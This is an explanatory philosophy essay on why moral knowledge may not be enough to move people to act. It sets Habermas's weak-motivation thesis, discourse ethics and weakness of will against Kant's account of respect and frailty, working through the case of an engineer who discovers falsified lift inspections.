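# Why knowing what is right may not be enough to do it: moral insight, weakness of will and social support in cognitivist ethics

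## What does it mean to know what is right and not do it?

Cognitivism in ethics is the view that moral judgements make claims that reasons can show to be correct or incorrect. For a cognitivist, someone who thinks slavery is wrong is correct, and someone who defends it has made a mistake that argument could in principle expose. It does not follow that knowing what is right is enough to make someone do it, or that anyone who claims to know and then does nothing must be confused or lying.

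Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist, was a cognitivist who thought that knowing what is right may not be enough to do it. Moral insight means accepting a moral judgement because one sees the reasons that justify it, rather than on a parent's or priest's word. Habermas thought such insight motivates people only weakly. It gives a person a reason to act and troubles the conscience, but other motives may override it. It therefore needs support from upbringing, people's sense of who they are, and institutions such as law.

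Suppose an engineer at a lift maintenance company discovers that colleagues have signed safety records for inspections they never made. She accepts that she ought to report them. She has looked for a good argument for keeping quiet and found none. Weeks later, she still has not reported them.

### Four explanations for one silence

The engineer may never really have accepted the judgement "I ought to report this". Perhaps she is repeating the company's code of conduct and means little more than "people expect this of me". The British philosopher R. M. Hare's view allows hardly any other explanation. According to the encyclopedia article *Weakness of Will*, Hare held that to assent to "I ought to do it" in the full evaluative sense is to assent to the command "Let me do it", and that a person who assents to this command will obey it if physically and psychologically able. On this view, if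 the engineer could have reported and did not, she never made the judgement in that sense. Few philosophers now go so far, and most accept that people sometimes act freely and intentionally against what they judge best.

The engineer may also have accepted the judgement but thought something else more important. A *pro tanto* reason, one that counts "to that extent", favours an act but may not settle whether to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a joke. That it is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What one ought to do all things considered depends on whether one reason outweighs the other. Suppose the engineer supports two children on her salary and concludes, after weighing her reasons, that their security comes first. She does not show weakness of will, because she has acted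 on her own verdict.

Habermas leaves little room for this diagnosis. Habermas (1998) argues in *Communicative Ethics* that someone who knows what is morally right also knows that there are no good reasons, of the kind that bear on whether a judgement is correct, to act otherwise. On this view, the children's security might shape the moral norm or be a motive that competes with it, but it could not be a good that outweighs an established duty. Many philosophers would disagree, and the engineer's case looks different depending on who is right.

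A third possibility is that she judged reporting to be the best thing to do, all things considered, but gave in and did not report. This is weakness of will, or *akrasia* in Greek, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. A person's better judgement is her judgement about which option is better given everything she takes to be relevant. On the standard definition, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out in 1970, an agent shows weakness of will if she acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Later writers usually add that she acts freely and still holds the judgement when she acts.

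Those additions exclude some similar cases. If by Monday she has persuaded herself that a report would do no good, she has changed her mind. If she panics so badly that she cannot press "send", she looks more like someone under compulsion. And if she made a firm resolution on Sunday, expecting to waver, and dropped it on Monday when she wavered, she was irresolute, which is what "weakness of will" properly means according to the philosopher Richard Holton. Philosophers have long puzzled over how anyone can meet all of Davidson's conditions at once, acting freely against a judgement they still hold.

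Finally, she may have accepted the judgement and not cared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the "amoralist" as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person could exist. Motivational internalists hold that sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, at least under specified conditions. Motivational externalists hold that it motivates a person only when combined with a separate desire or disposition. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution*, which concerns normative judgements in general, puts the externalist view baldly, as the claim that someone can make a genuine judgement and feel no motivation at all to act on it.

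So internalists and externalists can disagree about whether the four explanations are all distinct. A strict internalist will say that the indifferent engineer never really accepted the judgement, which turns the last explanation back into the first, while an externalist can believe her when she says that she accepts it.

How she feels afterwards offers some evidence of which case is hers. A bad conscience fits the engineer who gave way, and Habermas cites this experience to show that good reasons affect the will. The mother who put her children first may feel regret without thinking that she did wrong, while the indifferent engineer feels no guilt. This evidence is not conclusive, since people also feel guilty about things they do not believe to be wrong. Each case also calls for different help. Further argument might help someone who never saw the point of the norm, or who weighed things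 badly. It would do very little for someone who already agrees with it, and she might be helped more by a colleague willing to sign the report with her.

### Two senses of cognitivism

Analytic philosophers usually tie cognitivism to truth and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, cognitivists think that moral sentences can be true or false and that accepting one typically means holding a belief. Non-cognitivists such as Hare think that moral judgements express something other than belief, for example an attitude or a prescription.

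Habermas was a cognitivist in a looser sense. On his view, someone who says "One ought to report false inspection records" is claiming that the norm is right. He treated rightness as analogous to truth because people defend both kinds of claim with reasons against anyone who objects. But he did not think that a moral norm describes how things are, as "Nobody inspected this lift" does, and he denied that there is an independent moral order for it to match or fail to match.

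The analogy also has a limit. If everyone in the company agrees, after looking at the evidence, that the inspections never took place, they are agreeing on something that would be true even if they did not agree. But if everyone concerned agrees, for good reasons, that such things ought to be reported, their agreement helps to make the norm valid. A majority vote of the company's staff still could not make false records acceptable, because the passengers are concerned as well and the agreement has to rest on reasons alone.

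In both senses of cognitivism, to call a moral judgement true or right is to say that it is valid, which leaves open whether anyone will be motivated to act on it. Socrates combined a belief in moral knowledge with the further thesis that nobody acts against what he believes to be best except through ignorance. Cognitivism does not require that thesis, and Habermas leaves it out of his version.

### Reasons that justify and motives that move

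The word "reason" has two senses, and much of the confusion about the engineer comes from conflating them. A *normative*, or justifying, reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is the one for which a person actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in favour of it, and may also be the reason she acts. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, in which case the reduction in obesity would still justify the tax but play no part in motivating her.

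The danger to passengers is a justifying reason for the engineer to report. If she reported out of a grudge against her manager, her act would be right, but her motive would not be the reason that justifies it. In fact, she sees the justifying reason and does not act on it. What moves her instead, perhaps fear of losing her job, is not something she would offer as a justification.

Not everyone accepts a clean separation between knowing what is right and being motivated to do it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead her to the act from motivations she already has. On that view, an engineer whose existing motivations could not lead her to report would have no reason to do so, however many passengers were at risk. Habermas needs the separation because he holds that a norm's validity does not depend on what any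 one person happens to want. But even on Williams's view, the engineer has a reason to report in most versions of the case, because she feels the pull of what she ought to do and can deliberate from that motivation.

The *will* is the capacity to settle on a course of action and carry it out. *Autonomy* means independence in everyday speech, but it has a more demanding sense that comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant: the capacity of a will to be determined by moral reasons that it recognises as its own law. An autonomous person obeys morality in something like the way a citizen obeys a law she helped to write.

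### A test for norms

To say that the engineer's judgement is justified, Habermas needs an account of justification. The one he developed with his colleague Karl-Otto Apel is discourse ethics, the theory that a norm is valid only if all concerned could accept it in free argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains "discourse" as a technical term for what people do when their ordinary shared understandings break down and they stop acting on a disputed claim to give each other reasons for and against it. Discourse presupposes that nobody who could make a relevant contribution is shut out, that everybody has an equal chance to speak, that the speakers mean what they say, and that only the better reasons decide who says yes or no.

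Two principles carry the theory:

- **(D), the discourse principle.** A norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in practical discourse, that is, in argument about what to do.
- **(U), the principle of universalisation.** A norm is valid when all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the consequences and side effects that can be foreseen for each person's interests and values if people generally observe it.

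(D) gives a condition but no way to tell whether a norm meets it. For moral norms, (U) is the rule of argument that provides one. Kant asked each person to consider whether she could will her principle of action as a universal law, which she can do alone. Under (U), the question is what all of them could will together, and each person has to consider the norm from everyone else's position as well as her own.

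The case for (U) is shaky. Habermas first hoped to derive it from the presuppositions of argument and a thin idea of what justifying a norm involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his critics and at most one of his followers thinks the derivation works logically, and he came to present (U) more modestly, as the hypothesis that best explains how people justify norms. This weakens a theory meant to convince even the moral sceptic. It matters less for the question about motivation, which arises for any norm a person finds justified, whatever test she used.

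We can apply (U) to the engineer's norm, which we can state as the rule that anyone who learns at work that colleagues have falsified safety inspections ought to report it to someone with the power to act. If people generally observed this norm, passengers would travel in lifts that someone had actually inspected. The colleagues who signed the false records would face discipline, perhaps dismissal, and the company would have to pay for the inspections it had been skipping. The people who made reports would risk anger at work, or worse.

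The colleague who signed can object that he will lose his job under the norm, and his objection counts because (U) takes everyone's interests into account. But he has to give a reason that the passengers could accept too, and "you should carry the risk so that I can keep my wage" is unlikely to be one. He also relies on other people's inspections when he rides in lifts. The people who would have to do the reporting have a better objection, which is that retaliation is a foreseeable side effect. They might fairly insist on a norm that includes protection, such as a confidential channel. Applying the test can therefore lead people to revise a norm as well as accept or reject it, and here the revised norm stays very close to the engineer's original judgement.

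This exercise has two gaps. First, one person ran it on paper, whereas Habermas wanted real people to have the argument. Yet he also has to let participants speak for those who are absent, since nobody could assemble everyone a norm affects, including the unborn. Some critics conclude that his procedure then hardly differs from Kant's solitary one. Second, a general norm still has to fit the particular situation, which requires a further judgement of appropriateness. Suppose that it does fit, and even that the whole company, the passengers and the regulator have met, argued honestly and agreed.

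The engineer then has a justified norm and a justified judgement that she ought to report, but she still has not reported anything, and repeating the reasoning may not change that. Habermas writes, "There is no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action." The rules of argument govern how people use reasons while they are arguing, and on his account they have no immediate power to move anyone outside the discussion.

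### What is in dispute

Philosophers use cases like the engineer's to argue about how strongly moral insight motivates action. Habermas says it motivates only weakly, internalists say it must provide at least some motivation, and externalists say it may provide none without a separate desire. Psychologists have tried to measure this motivation. The *judgement–action gap* is the measured difference between what an agent judges right and what the agent does.

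Another question is whether autonomy requires more than Habermas grants. If an autonomous will is one that moral reasons determine, then an engineer who reports only once the law protects her from dismissal may seem to owe her good conduct to the law. One could reply that the protection merely removed an obstacle and that the moral reason still determined her will. The answer matters a great deal for Habermas, who wanted to keep Kant's idea of self-legislation while admitting that insight needs help.

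Support from outside the moral argument comes partly from the person herself and partly from the society around her. *Moral identity* is how central being moral is to a person's understanding of who she is. An engineer who could not live with being someone who kept quiet has a motive to speak up that the argument alone did not supply. G. W. F. Hegel, Kant's successor and critic, used the word *Sittlichkeit*, usually translated as "ethical life", for moral norms embodied in a society's customs, roles and institutions. Where reporting is customary among engineers, they need little resolve to do it. *Postconventional morality* gives up some of that ease because it tests norms by general principles instead of accepting them from custom or authority. Anyone who tests a norm with (U) is reasoning in this way, and may conclude that a custom she had relied on for years is unjustified.

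Applying (U) also means considering what would happen if people generally observed the norm, but in the engineer's company they plainly do not. Her colleagues falsify the records, nobody else has come forward, and she may be the only one to suffer if she does. Habermas uses the term *Zumutbarkeit* (reasonable expectation) for the condition that a moral demand can fairly be made of someone in their actual circumstances. If the demand that she come forward does not meet this condition, her silence may not be a failure of will.

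## Why does Habermas say moral insight has only weak motivating force?

Habermas put this thesis most sharply in reply to the German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer. In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), Wellmer argued that discourse ethics could not derive moral duties from the rules of argument. He reasoned that obligations to be rational concern arguments regardless of who makes them, whereas moral obligations concern people, even those whose arguments are poor.

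Suppose the engineer tells her manager that nobody visited a certain lift on the date in the record. If he is arguing in good faith, he can't ignore the point just because she is junior to him, and he would have to answer it even if it had come in an anonymous note. But the rules of argument don't require him to talk to her in the first place or forbid him to sack her afterwards. They give him even less guidance about a two-year-old who rides in the lift every morning and has never argued about norms, though he still owes that child a safe lift.

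This was awkward for discourse ethics, because Apel had hoped to show that anyone who argues has already accepted the equal standing of everyone else and so contradicts himself by denying it. If Wellmer is right, a person can easily avoid the contradiction by being scrupulously fair in discussion and acting as he likes afterwards.

Habermas replied in section 3 of "Remarks on Discourse Ethics" (in *Justification and Application*, 1993), and he conceded a good deal. He had already written in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983) that people can shake off the demands of argument when they stop arguing. In the later essay he distinguished two kinds of "must". People who argue must treat each other as equals in roughly the way that chess players must move bishops diagonally. Someone who breaks either rule has stopped arguing or playing, but has not necessarily wronged anybody.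 The "must" in "you must not falsify safety records" is about what people do to each other, and it has to come from a justified norm. The presuppositions of argument help to explain why (U) is the right test for such norms, but they do not themselves regulate action.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of where duties come from. A norm that passes (U) can protect the two-year-old, because her interests count even if someone else has to speak for her. But Habermas acknowledges that (U) does nothing to close the gap between having a duty and carrying it out. Without the support of upbringing, identity and institutions, accepting a moral judgement means only that a person knows she has no good reason to act otherwise.

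That is a very modest claim, because it is only about what the engineer knows. Someone who was certain of it would still have to guess what she will do on Monday. Beyond it, Habermas grants only "the weak motivating force of good reasons". To see why he thinks this force is weak, we need his account of what reason does when people decide how to act.

### Three ways of asking "What should I do?"

Another essay in the same book, "On the Pragmatic, the Ethical, and the Moral Employments of Practical Reason", distinguishes three questions that people ask in the same words. Reason relates differently to the will in each.

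The *pragmatic* question is how to get what one wants. Habermas's example is a broken bicycle that its owner uses every day. She wants it to work again and has to find out whether to repair it or buy another. By reasoning, she can work out which option is cheaper or quicker and rank her preferences if she can't satisfy them all, but she takes the preferences themselves as given. The answer is a recommendation of the form "if you want this, do that", addressed to someone who is free to choose and already wants something.

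Sometimes the wants themselves are in doubt. If the engineer asks whether she should stay in her trade at all, she is asking an *ethical* question in Habermas's narrow sense, one about who she is, who she would like to be, and what a good life would be for her. To answer it she has to interpret her own history, and the answer is addressed to her resolve to live a life she can regard as really hers. Here reason and will shape each other. Someone who concludes after long reflection that she is a teacher at heart, but feels no inclination to teach, has probably misread herself.

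A *moral* question arises when one person's actions affect other people's interests and the people involved need a norm that everyone could accept. One example is whether anyone who discovers falsified inspections ought to report them. The answer appeals to the engineer's capacity for autonomy and does not depend on what she happens to want or what kind of life suits her. On Habermas's account, moral insight completely determines an autonomous will.

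The definition of autonomy does not establish how many people have an autonomous will, or when, even though it seems to imply that reason should influence the will most strongly in moral matters. Habermas holds that in the world as we know it, an autonomous will is effective only to the extent that good reasons outweigh a person's other motives, a limit he accuses Kant of overlooking. The engineer has the capacity for autonomy even if she doesn't report, but whether she exercises it depends partly on how frightened she is.

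Habermas's best explanation of why moral insight motivates only weakly is in a remark about (U) in *The Inclusion of the Other* (1998), the book from which *Communicative Ethics* comes. People bring their ordinary interests and values into a moral discussion as reasons. When they look for something they could all accept, Habermas writes, these reasons "cast off their agent-relative meaning" and take on an epistemic one. An agent-relative reason counts for a particular person because of how it concerns her. An epistemic reason, as he uses the phrase, bears on whether a judgement is correct.

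The prospect of losing his wage moves the colleague who signed the false records in a way that it does not move a stranger. In the discussion, he has to present it as a loss that anyone in his position would suffer, so that the others can weigh it against the danger to passengers. The engineer has to do the same with her fear of retaliation, and a passenger with the wish to get home safely. The conclusion they reach holds for all of them because nobody could give an interest extra weight for being their own. But people were moved so strongly by their interests because those interests were theirs. The engineer therefore leaves the discussion with an excellent reason to report that has no special connection to anything she wanted when she came in.

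She may still be moved if she cares a great deal about passengers, or about being able to justify herself to them, but the discussion doesn't guarantee that she does.

### Duties that bind without bending

Later in "Remarks", Habermas writes that duties "bind" the will but do not "bend" it. A duty gives the will a direction and reasons for taking it. Fear instead pushes the will, whether or not there is anything to be afraid of, and strong enough fear can make a person do something she sees no justification for.

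The English bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler drew much the same distinction in 1726, between the authority of conscience and its power. He thought that conscience would govern the world if it had as much power as it has authority. Similarly, a court order still binds a person who has fled abroad, and his escape has no bearing on whether the judge was right.

When Habermas calls the force of good reasons weak, he is describing how little they motivate people, not how well they justify an action. The engineer might have a conclusive case for reporting and still feel little motivation to do it.

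But "weak" could mean either that other motives can override moral insight or that moral insight usually contributes very little, and Habermas does not separate the two. His arguments support only the first claim. A motive can be strong even if others can override it, and some people do report falsified records because they think they ought to, even when they suffer greatly for it. How often moral insight prevails, and how much it contributes when it does, are empirical questions that an analysis of practical reason cannot answer.

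### What religion supplied

Habermas also has a historical argument. A believer who expects God's judgement has a powerful reason to do what is right, because her salvation depends on how she lives. God's commands also tell her what is right, so her moral knowledge and her motive to act on it come from the same source.

Habermas argues that when people stop relying on religion to justify their norms, they can know what is right without being motivated to do it, because there is "no profane substitute for the hope of personal salvation", which he calls the strongest motive for obeying moral commands. They also can no longer assume that acting rightly is part of living well. A believer who follows the example of a saint or redeemer treats honesty as part of the life she is trying to lead. A modern citizen who accepts a norm because it is equally in everyone's interest may find that it interferes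 with her own plans, and she has no assurance that following it will make her better off, even in the very long run.

Habermas applies this diagnosis to his own theory. He says discourse ethics separates judgement from action even further by placing the moral point of view in rational discourse. People now also see their obligations as coming from norms they worked out together and may have got wrong. Such norms are unlikely to inspire the awe that divine commands did.

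This argument explains well why a secular ethics of duty might have a problem of motivation that its religious predecessor could claim to have solved, but religion may not have solved it. St Paul, who firmly believed in salvation, complained to the Romans that he did not do the good he wanted to do, and Christian writers have made the same complaint ever since. Believing that eternity is at stake evidently does not close the gap between judgement and conduct, and Habermas's remarks give no evidence of how much the gap widened when that belief faded. He asserts rather than shows that salvation was the strongest motive, though the claim is plausible for people who were convinced of salvation.

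It is also doubtful that the hope of salvation was a *moral* motive. An engineer who reports the false records solely to avoid hell has a pragmatic reason, even though the stakes are unusually high. On a strict view of morality, which Kant shared, she lost an incentive to do what morality requires when she lost her faith, and if she had never acted from any other motive, she had never acted on moral insight. This objection applies less to the other loss, that of a life in which being good and living well belong together. A believer who is honest out of love for God isn't seeking a reward, so a secular society can't easily replace her motive by offering one.

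Habermas did not regard the matter as settled. In *An Awareness of What Is Missing*, an essay from 2007, he worried that secular morality addresses people as individuals and gives them little impulse to act together against injustice. Kreide (2022), in *Why Be Moral?*, discusses Habermas's two-volume history of philosophy from 2019 as a postmetaphysical theory of moral motivation, one that does not depend on God or on a moral order built into the universe. That history connects individual motivation with what whole societies have learned about morality over time. So three decades after "Remarks", Habermas was still looking for a partial replacement for the motive he thought people had lost.

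### Rational motivation in two texts

Habermas seems to have changed his mind about how far reason motivates between "Remarks" and *The Inclusion of the Other*. "Remarks" says that validity claims have "rationally motivating force". A validity claim is a claim that a speaker puts forward for others to accept or dispute, such as that a statement is true or that a norm is right. In the later book, Habermas says that moral insight, unlike pragmatic reasons, "does not itself constitute a rational motive". It is unclear how something could have rationally motivating force without being a rational motive.

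Part of the answer is that motivating someone to accept a claim differs from motivating her to act on it. When a dispatcher tells the engineer that lift 4 is out of service, she usually believes him without seeing the log, because he has in effect undertaken to back up what he says. His claim motivates her to say yes. The later book likewise describes yes or no responses as "rationally motivated", and refers to an agreement that epistemic reasons motivate. In these passages the participants are motivated to agree, and someone can agree wholeheartedly without acting on what she has agreed to.

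That can't be the whole answer, because Habermas also accepts in both texts that good reasons have some effect on the will. In the later one, he does so in the sentence just before he denies that moral insight is a rational motive. So by "rational motive" he must mean more than a rational consideration that has some effect on what a person wants to do.

A few pages later, Habermas distinguishes an agreement reached in discourse from a contract, which gives a clue to what he means by a rational motive. The parties to a contract are "rationally motivated from the egocentric perspective of each participant". A lift company and the owner of a building, for example, each sign because it suits them, even if neither thinks the terms especially just. If a rational motive is of this sort, then Habermas is denying only that the engineer learns from moral insight how reporting would serve aims she already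 has. He can deny that and still hold that the insight gives her some motivation to report.

On this reading the two texts are consistent, but only if "rationally motivated" changes its meaning within a few pages of the same chapter, and Habermas does not warn his readers of the change. There is little sign that he had simply lowered his estimate of what reasons can do, since "Remarks" already calls the force of good reasons weak and the later book repeats that they affect the will. The later book does add a comparison with pragmatic reasons, which is harder to defend.

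### Are pragmatic reasons any stronger?

The owner of the broken bicycle leaves the house at half past five because the repair shop closes at six. This reason has force for her because she wants the bicycle back. If she had decided to walk to work from now on, the shop's closing time would not motivate her.

If pragmatic reasons in general work like this, Habermas's comparison is unfair to moral insight. A pragmatic recommendation applies only to people who have the relevant aim, so everyone it applies to already has a motive. A moral duty applies to everyone in the situation, including people with no wish to do what is right. The difference in motivation may therefore come from which people are being compared, rather than from any weakness in moral insight. We should compare the bicycle owner with an engineer who already wants to do right by the passengers. Learning that reporting is the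 right thing to do connects with her aim as directly as learning the closing time connects with the bicycle owner's.

Habermas could accept this and say that it is his point. If the duty to report falsified inspections applied only to people who wanted to protect passengers, the colleague who signed the records could escape it by not caring, so it wouldn't be a duty at all. But a moral judgement that applies to people whatever they want can't guarantee that they will want to act on it. This seems right, and it is a better argument for the weak-force thesis than any appeal to how moral and pragmatic reasons feel. But it makes the difference between the two kinds of reasons one of scope. Moral reasons apply to some people to whom pragmatic reasons don't, and some of those people have no existing motive that would lead them to act on the moral insight.

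It is less clear that weakness of will supports the contrast, as Habermas says it does. People often act against their better judgement about pragmatic matters, and Davidson's definition of weakness of will does not mention morality. A man with toothache knows that he should see a dentist, wants the pain to stop, has the number in front of him, and doesn't ring. If failing to act on a judgement showed that it was not a rational motive, pragmatic judgements would not be rational motives either. The example shows that even an aim a person really has may not be enough to make him act.

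Some philosophers would reject the assumption that pragmatic reasons depend on aims already held. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a person who expects to need Italian in a few weeks has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she wants to today, and that seeing this reason can produce the desire. He also argued that other people's interests can give us reasons in a similar way, even if we do not already want to help them.

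Nagel's view would also raise a problem for Habermas. If recognising a future need can move a person who had no prior desire to prepare for it, Habermas would need to explain why recognising a passenger's need could not do the same. If recognising a future need cannot move a person in this way, because every reason needs a desire in order to motivate, then pragmatic reasons have no motivating force of their own, and their apparent advantage comes from the desires. Either way, Habermas's contrast between pragmatic and moral reasons does not seem to be a contrast between reasons that are motives and reasons that aren't.

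The weak-force thesis still holds even if pragmatic reasons motivate people no better than moral ones do. It requires only that a person can accept a moral judgement without being sufficiently motivated to act on it.

### Is a bad conscience evidence?

Habermas also has to show that moral reasons have some motivating force, however weak. Otherwise moral insight would not move anyone to act, and everything would depend on the supports around it. His evidence is the bad conscience that "plagues" people when they act against their better judgement. If moral reasons had no force for the engineer, it would be hard to explain why she lies awake.

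One possible answer is that her parents punished her for keeping quiet about wrongdoing, and she has felt uneasy about doing so ever since. On this account, her sleeplessness results from training. The reasons she can give for reporting may be good, but they don't keep her awake.

Huckleberry Finn is the best-known example of someone whose conscience isn't based on good reasons. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case famous in a 1974 essay. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him because he has grown up believing that this is helping to steal Miss Watson's property. His discomfort shows that he has absorbed a norm, but not that he has seen reasons that justify it, because the morality behind it is indefensible.

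So guilt might support Habermas if it changes when a person's reasons change, but its presence alone does not. Suppose the engineer finds a second logbook proving that her colleagues did inspect the lifts and only entered the wrong dates. If her guilt about keeping quiet disappears that afternoon, it was responding to her judgement about the facts, but if it lasts for months, training looks like the better explanation.

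Some people also come to feel guilty about things nobody taught them to feel guilty about. Someone who grew up eating meat at every meal, and was never scolded for it, may read an argument about animal suffering, find no flaw in it, and start to feel bad about eating meat. It is hard to explain why she feels guilty about this, and why the guilt began when it did, without mentioning the argument.

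A defender of the training account can still reply that her upbringing gave her a general tendency to feel bad about doing whatever she believes is wrong. The argument changed her belief, and this tendency then made her feel guilty. The reply is a good one and seems compatible with everything we know about the case. Reasons still have a real influence, because they determine *what* she feels guilty about, but the guilt also depends on a tendency that the reasons did not provide. A person without that tendency could follow the argument equally well and eat the chop without guilt.

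Habermas could accept much of this, since he says himself that insight needs the support of upbringing. But the evidence then shows only that good reasons can redirect the conscience of people who have acquired one, not that reasons move the will unaided, even weakly.

Timing is also a problem, because the guilt Habermas describes comes after a person has acted against her judgement, whereas a motive has to operate beforehand. The engineer's remorse on Tuesday is at best indirect evidence that something was pulling her towards reporting on Monday. If she remembers such a pull, that would be better evidence, but she may have felt nothing until it was too late to report.

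People can foresee guilt and act to avoid it. But if the engineer reports only to spare herself a sleepless night, she is again acting on a pragmatic reason, much as if she were avoiding a fine. The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat thought that moral obligation depends on sanctions, including inner ones such as guilt and shame. Habermas thought that this gets the order wrong, because a person feels guilty only about breaking a norm that she already takes to be valid. Even Huck feels guilty only because he thinks he is doing wrong.

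## Does Kant's idea of autonomy require that moral insight be enough?

Kant, too, put the judgement before the feeling. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he argues that people feel respect for the moral law because they already recognise its claim on them. If he is right, moral insight produces a motive by itself, and Habermas may have conceded too much when he said that insight needs support.

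Kant's moral law is the principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will keep quiet when speaking up could get me fired". Kant holds that an autonomous person gives the moral law to herself. Whether Habermas can keep this idea while calling moral insight weak depends on how much power over conduct the idea requires insight to have.

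### From law to respect

Kant calls whatever moves a person to act an *incentive*, and he thinks that only some kinds of will need one. Fernandes (2019) explains in *A pedra filosofal de Kant* that a holy will such as God's has no incentives, because it never sees what is good without also willing it. Human beings, however, can see what is good and want something else. Kant concludes that when they do act morally, the law itself has to be what moves them.

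Kant admits that he cannot explain how the moral law could move anyone directly, because that would mean explaining how a free will is possible, which he says no human being can do. Instead, he describes what must happen in a person's mind when the law does move her.

On Kant's account, the engineer's judgement that she ought to report the false records can determine her will without depending on a wish that reporting would satisfy. Walsh (2024), in *Kant's Principia Diiudicationis and Executionis*, quotes Kant's condition for an action to have moral worth: the objective ground of the action must also be the subjective one. For her report to have moral worth, whatever makes it right must also be what moves her to make it.

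Her judgement then conflicts with her inclinations, which Kant sorts into self-love and self-conceit. Self-love is concern for one's own welfare, and the moral law only restricts it. The engineer may still want her salary and a quiet life, provided she pursues them in ways compatible with reporting. Self-conceit is a high opinion of oneself that doesn't depend on having acted well. If she thinks that an engineer of her experience can decide for herself which rules matter, she is treating her own preferences as a law for everyone else. Kant says that the moral law "strikes down" self-conceit altogether, since nobody has a claim to esteem that is independent of how they have behaved.

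She experiences this as humiliation. But she also recognises that what has humbled her has the authority to do so, and this turns her humiliation into respect. Kant adds that removing an obstacle to a motive amounts to strengthening it. With her self-importance out of the way, less stops her from acting on her judgement.

Kant illustrates the feeling of respect with a remark by the French writer Fontenelle, who said that he bowed to a great man but his spirit did not. Kant replies that his own spirit bows to a humble, ordinary man in whom he sees more integrity than in himself, whether he likes it or not and however high he holds his own head. People can feel this when a junior colleague admits a mistake that they themselves would have hidden.

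Kant denies that respect is one more desire. In his view, the engineer who reports out of respect is not like someone who reports out of fear of prison, because respect is morality itself, regarded as an incentive, rather than an incentive *to* morality. His readers still disagree about what the feeling contributes. Some think that recognising the law's authority provides all the motivation, and that respect is simply what this recognition feels like. The philosopher Richard McCarty thinks that respect is a psychological force that has to be stronger than competing motives for the person to act on it.

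Kant's account describes how insight *could* move a person without the help of some other desire, but it doesn't show that insight ever does. He claims to know in advance of experience that the law must produce a feeling, because inclinations rest on feeling and anything that thwarts them must therefore be felt. But this argument assumes that the law determines the will against inclination, which is what a sceptic doubts. Someone who thinks that the engineer's bad conscience comes from her upbringing will say the same about her respect for the law. Nor does anything in the account imply that respect will outweigh inclination, so the engineer could be thoroughly humbled on Sunday night and still say nothing on Monday.

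### What reason can do and what it will do

People often treat at least three claims about the power of reason as a single view of Kant's. The first is that reason can move the will without relying on a desire the person already has. The second, which is much stronger, is that reason always prevails over other motives. The third is that an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. Kant accepts the first and third but denies that reason always prevails in human beings.

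An example from the *Critique* shows the difference between "can" and "will". A prince orders a man, on pain of immediate execution, to give false evidence against an honourable person whom the prince wants to destroy. Kant says that the man might not dare to predict whether he would refuse, but must admit that he *could*, and that he knows this because he is aware that he ought to.

The use of "ought" in morality is evidence against the idea that reason always prevails. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that moral principles take the form of commands because the human will does not necessarily do what reason recognises as good. There would be no point in telling a perfectly rational being that it ought to keep its promises, since it would keep them anyway. If reason always prevailed in people too, moral principles would describe how they behave instead of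 being commands.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant also claims that an action has moral worth only if it is done from duty. A shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business does the right thing but deserves no moral credit. A man whose grief has left him without sympathy, but who still helps others because he ought to, does deserve credit. This claim is about how to assess an action once someone has done it, and has no bearing on how often people act from duty. Kant was pessimistic about that, and thought that nobody could establish with certainty even one case of an action done purely from duty, because people may be moved by self-love they can't detect. The engineer might report and never know whether she did so purely from duty.

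Nobody could act from duty alone if reason could not move the will unaided. But a person might think that reason can do this and still give moral credit to someone who helps out of kindness, as many of Kant's critics do. So the claim about moral worth depends on the claim about what reason can do, but not the reverse.

### Kant on failure

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant distinguishes three grades of a human "propensity to evil", the mildest of which is frailty. According to Tizzard (2021), in *Kantian Moral Psychology and Human Weakness*, Kant explains frailty with St Paul's complaint that he does not do what he wants to do. A frail person has adopted the good as her principle, but when she has to act on it, it is weaker than her inclinations.

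An impure person needs other incentives besides the law to do what duty requires. An engineer would be impure if she accepted that she ought to report the false records but would do so only if the regulator also paid her a reward. A depraved person puts self-love first and does her duty only if it suits her, though her outward conduct may be faultless for years if honesty happens to serve her interests.

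Frailty is close to what philosophers now call weakness of will, though Tizzard notes that Kant's term is broader. Kant plainly thinks frailty is common, but he also holds people responsible for it, which is why he counts it as a kind of evil instead of an illness.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defines virtue as the moral strength of a human being's will in doing her duty, and says that we can measure this strength only by the obstacles it overcomes. He represents virtue as +*a*, moral weakness as 0 and vice as −*a*. On this scheme, weakness is a lack of strength and involves no bad principle. This is hard to reconcile with his calling frailty a grade of evil four years earlier, and his interpreters have had to choose which to emphasise. Either way, the definition of virtue would make no sense if insight were enough, because people would become virtuous as soon as they understood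 their duty, with no further strength to acquire.

Kant was already worrying about this problem in his ethics lectures of the 1770s. In a remark that Fernandes discusses, he said that nobody understands, or ever will, how the understanding could have the power to move anyone. The understanding can certainly judge, he said, but seeing how its judgement could become an incentive that drives the will to act would be like finding the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. In the same lectures, he separated the principle by which people judge an action from the one by which they carry it out, and said that someone who judges an action to be good is still a long way from doing it.

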